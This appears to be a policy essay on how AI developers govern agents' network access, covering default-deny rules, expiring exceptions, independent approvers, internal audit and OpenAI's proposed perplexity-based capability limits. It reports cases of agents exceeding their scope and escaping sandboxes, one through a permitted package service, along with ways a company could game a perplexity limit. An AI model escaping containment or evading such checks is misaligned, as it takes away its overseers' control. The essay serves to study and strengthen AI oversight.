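| AISI's test | AISI's testers | AISI | A risk judgement made for earlier models | Agents exceeded their scope in 10 of 122 runs |

Anthropic and OpenAI showed restraint mostly when deciding about a whole model, such as whether to release it or how to treat it after a worrying test result. The worst failures followed smaller decisions about a test or a service, or happened because nobody made a decision. Neither company has published a case in which a named approver refused an engineer's request for a particular connection.

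This pattern may partly reflect which cases get published, so the cases can't show how often each structure works. They do suggest that people can resist pressure only when they have a formal decision to make.

Research on internal deployment helps explain why smaller decisions get less scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders can observe signals from a public release but not from internal use. Pressure may also be greatest inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a developer whose models can do AI research gains most by using them itself, because each advance helps it extend its lead. It might release less to the public to keep that advantage. The same paper found in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". That is no longer quite true of OpenAI, which required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation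 before broader internal use, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

### How exceptions build up

Default-deny resists pressure because connections stay closed if nobody acts. An engineer who wants one opened has to ask, give a reason and get someone to sign the approval. Under default-allow, a security team has to notice the connection and argue for closing it, usually when someone already relies on it.

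A network block fails if one of its exceptions gives the agent another way out. In July, OpenAI's controls blocked one agent's direct outbound connection, but the agent reached the internet through the package service, which OpenAI had permitted.

Suppose a company approves five exceptions a week. After a year, it has 260 open connections if they never expire, but only about 21 if each expires after 30 days. A reviewer who wants to check how pairs of connections might work together has 33,670 pairs to check in the first case and 210 in the second. Expiry dates also make engineers ask again for connections they still need, perhaps after the model has become more capable.

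NASA's space shuttle programme shows how an exception can come to seem normal. Insulating foam repeatedly broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle, which the design requirements did not allow. Because the shuttles kept landing safely, managers began to treat the strikes as acceptable. In January 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout the organisation, which had tolerated the foam strikes "without sufficient engineering justification".

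A developer can make the same mistake with a connection that has caused no trouble so far, as AISI did when it kept allowing live internet access while models improved.

### Who should grant the exceptions?

When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reviewed NASA's shuttle programme, the managers who had to keep launches on time could also decide which safety requirements to waive. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," as quoted by Warwick for the aviation publisher FlightGlobal. The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost.

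An AI developer could set up a similar authority for network access. The authority would own the firewall rules, approve every exception and have a budget that the research teams could not cut. A researcher would still explain why a test needed a package service, but could not approve the service's internet connection. The authority could also order a stop, although there is good reason to let on-call staff do that too.

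Formal independence is not enough. NASA had safety staff, and the investigators found that the staff's silence had undermined oversight. Approvers need to see the evidence and be willing to object, and their careers should not depend on the people whose requests they refuse.

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of having reviewers work for the company they are checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check on its behalf whether the aircraft met its requirements. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional committee later found that this arrangement created "inherent conflicts of interest", and that several representatives had failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to AirInsight. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing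 in 2016, but Business Jet Traveler reports that the concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes.

The FAA's own experts were more independent, but their managers could overrule them. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported the committee's finding that FAA managers had done so "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's majority staff wrote the House report, so it is one side's account of a politically sensitive subject, but it identifies specific ways an independent review can fail.

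OpenAI's September guidelines have a similar weakness, because the person who writes the dissenting report on a training run belongs to the team that wants to carry it out. That person understands the run well but may be reluctant to delay colleagues. Senior leaders can still veto the run, but an outsider can't test whether this works without knowing how often they have used the veto and whether anyone overruled them.

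The comparison with aerospace has limits. NASA launched a few shuttles a year, and an aircraft's design changes little once the FAA has certified it. An AI developer may decide on thousands of connections for models that change during training, so a committee cannot examine each one as thoroughly. Engineers can also measure how much force a wing panel will withstand. A sandbox is harder to assess because an agent, unlike foam striking a shuttle's wing, may search for the weakest part.

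The FAA could also legally refuse to certify the 737 MAX. No regulator has comparable power to refuse a connection to an AI developer's sandbox, so the Boeing case shows the erosion of a check that AI governance doesn't yet have. An AI developer can shut down a test and run it again next week, whereas NASA could not call off a flight once Columbia was in orbit. The developer can therefore more easily give many people the authority to stop a test.

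### Rules that depend on a capability finding

Under a capability trigger, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains. They do this before they know which product or experiment the rule will delay, so no particular team yet has a reason to fight it.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August is the best evidence that such a rule can restrict access. The company stopped internal work that lacked the required controls, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level, so a team had less room to keep working while it argued about the test results. But this happened weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when the need for caution was unusually obvious.

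A company can weaken the trigger by changing the threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI are both free to do in their own frameworks. It can also keep the wording but apply it more leniently, which is hard to detect once models pass most of the simple tests and the decision rests on staff judgement. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* argued that Anthropic had been right to release Opus 4.6 under its existing level of safeguards, but that its process for making such judgements was "breaking down". It also expressed doubt that the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

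Outside reviewers can test such a judgement if the developer gives them enough material. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR noted that the report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own research tests and internal monitoring. A reader with only the public version could not have done the same check.

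A capability trigger also has no effect until someone determines that the model has reached the threshold. The model that led the July attack was more capable than OpenAI had realised, and its network access should have been limited from the start, whatever its rating. A capability trigger therefore works better as an addition to default-deny than as a replacement for it.

### What a board can know

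A board with a veto can resist pressure from a chief executive because it can replace them. But directors can only veto decisions they hear about. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that most directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear.

Schuett's remedy comes from the three-lines model, which many banks and listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The staff who make the product manage its risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit is separate from both and reports to the board on whether the arrangement works.

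At an AI developer, a research team might request a connection and a security team might approve it. An internal auditor would then check whether the security team had followed its own rules. The auditor would not need to understand every experiment. Suppose that 5% of the open connections have no recorded approval. If the auditor picks 60 at random and looks for the paperwork, the chance of finding at least one unapproved connection is

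1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The auditor could take that result straight to the board. Executives could still explain it, but they could not keep it from the directors.

Schuett thinks developers need this check because a pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. He found no public sign that any of the leading developers had an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) still found little evidence that outside checks extended beyond particular models and security standards to how a whole company makes decisions.

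Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of internal audit:

| What the auditor examines | Examples | How quickly the result goes out of date | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous abilities, refusals | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Access controls, logs, monitoring | At a medium rate | Medium |
| Governance | Release decisions, escalation, power to override controls | Slowly | Low |

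By these ratings, a developer could audit who overrides its network rules more cheaply than it could retest every model. But the ratings assume that decision rights seldom change, and OpenAI announced new rules in August, September and November 2026. An annual audit could easily examine a process that the company had already replaced. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, more than three would come out between annual audits. They also consider quarterly and continuous audits, which would keep up better but take more of the safety teams' time.

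Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, though companies that set up good audit teams may also be better run in other ways. He accepts that few people know both auditing and AI, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Outside auditors can make up for some of the lost independence.

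Even a well-informed board may not be able to enforce its decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. After criticism from staff and a public outcry, directors who had removed him had to resign, and he returned as chief executive. Schuett cautions that many details are not public, and the dispute was not about a network connection, but it shows that a board's legal power can be much weaker in practice if staff and investors side with the executive.

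Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a case in which its board, or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, reversed a decision to widen a model's access. Directors may have asked questions in private that changed a proposal before a vote. Minutes showing this would be better evidence that a board can resist pressure than an unused veto clause.

### The case for a quick decision

Each of these checks can slow useful work. Schuett cites GPT-4, which OpenAI studied and tested for six months before release. He thinks an internal audit could have found flaws in the risk assessment and delayed the model by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay worthwhile, but even a few days' wait could be excessive for a routine request to install a package.

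Staff who face long waits for approval may reuse a colleague's credential, run the agent on a less restricted machine or leave an old exception open in case they need it again. An unrecorded workaround is more dangerous than the exception an approver would have granted, because nobody knows to close it. No AI developer has published figures on how often its staff do this, but many customers turn off Claude Code's permission checks, which makes it plausible that staff also bypass controls.

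Slow approval can also delay defensive work. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, repeats an argument by its president, Greg Brockman, that there is a limited "defenders window" in which advanced models can help people secure important systems before similar attack tools become widespread. A developer's own security team faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding a flaw in a live service, and an agent could repair it today if it had access. A five-day review adds nearly a 5% chance of a break-in:

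1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If giving the agent access carries a 0.5% chance of an accident, the review could prevent much less harm than the delay might cause.

The argument supports fast review for limited access more than open access. The security team could give the agent a credential that works only on the affected service and expires that evening, then have someone outside the team review the decision the next day. For ordinary work, an approver could store commonly used packages inside the network so most engineers never need to ask. A company should also measure how long its approvals take, since long waits give staff a reason to look for ways around them.

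### Could competitors agree to hold back?

Internal checks don't remove the pressure from rivals. Suppose strict sandboxing slows a developer's research by 10%. If only one of two competitors adopts it, that company falls behind, but if both do, neither gains on the other. Each may therefore accept a limit it would reject alone, provided it can tell whether the other is complying.

OpenAI has argued for several such arrangements. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that earlier in 2026 the company proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, days after Anthropic called for an option to pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at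 maximum speed for much longer.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI developers would agree on limits to how capable their models may become relative to people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

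To compare models, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

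Anthropic responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company published its own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them.

Pretraining loss does not capture what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also worries that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries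 a greater risk of misalignment.

That last objection matters for access because models often use tools in sandboxes during reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore lead developers to run more agents in more environments, each with network settings to get right.

Kaplan suggests also tracking a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants more attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving. Measuring how well models evade monitoring would be more useful for deciding on network access than measuring how well they predict text, but it would be harder to standardise because the result would depend on each company's monitors.

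*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat on such a limit. A very capable model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Inspectors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from honest changes in training methods. Larsen and colleagues therefore want a competent third party to examine the training methods and data.

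Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company could keep discovering better training methods and leave them unused until the limit rose or it decided to withdraw. It could then catch up quickly, so the temptation to leave would grow the longer the agreement lasted. They would prefer to limit this research as well, but they still support OpenAI's proposal because even a temporary delay would provide more time and the participants could improve the standard later.

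Constantin points out that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Those details matter because OpenAI and Anthropic have already made some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. Without an outside check, each company would have to judge whether its rivals were keeping the agreement when it had the most to gain from deciding that they weren't.

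An agreement to limit models' capabilities would still leave each developer to choose its models' tools and connections. A model below the limit could escape through a badly configured package service. Developers could negotiate a separate rule, such as banning direct and indirect internet access during high-risk hacking tests, but an outsider can't verify compliance from a published test score. Someone would have to inspect the network, including any exceptions to the rule, often enough to notice when those exceptions changed.
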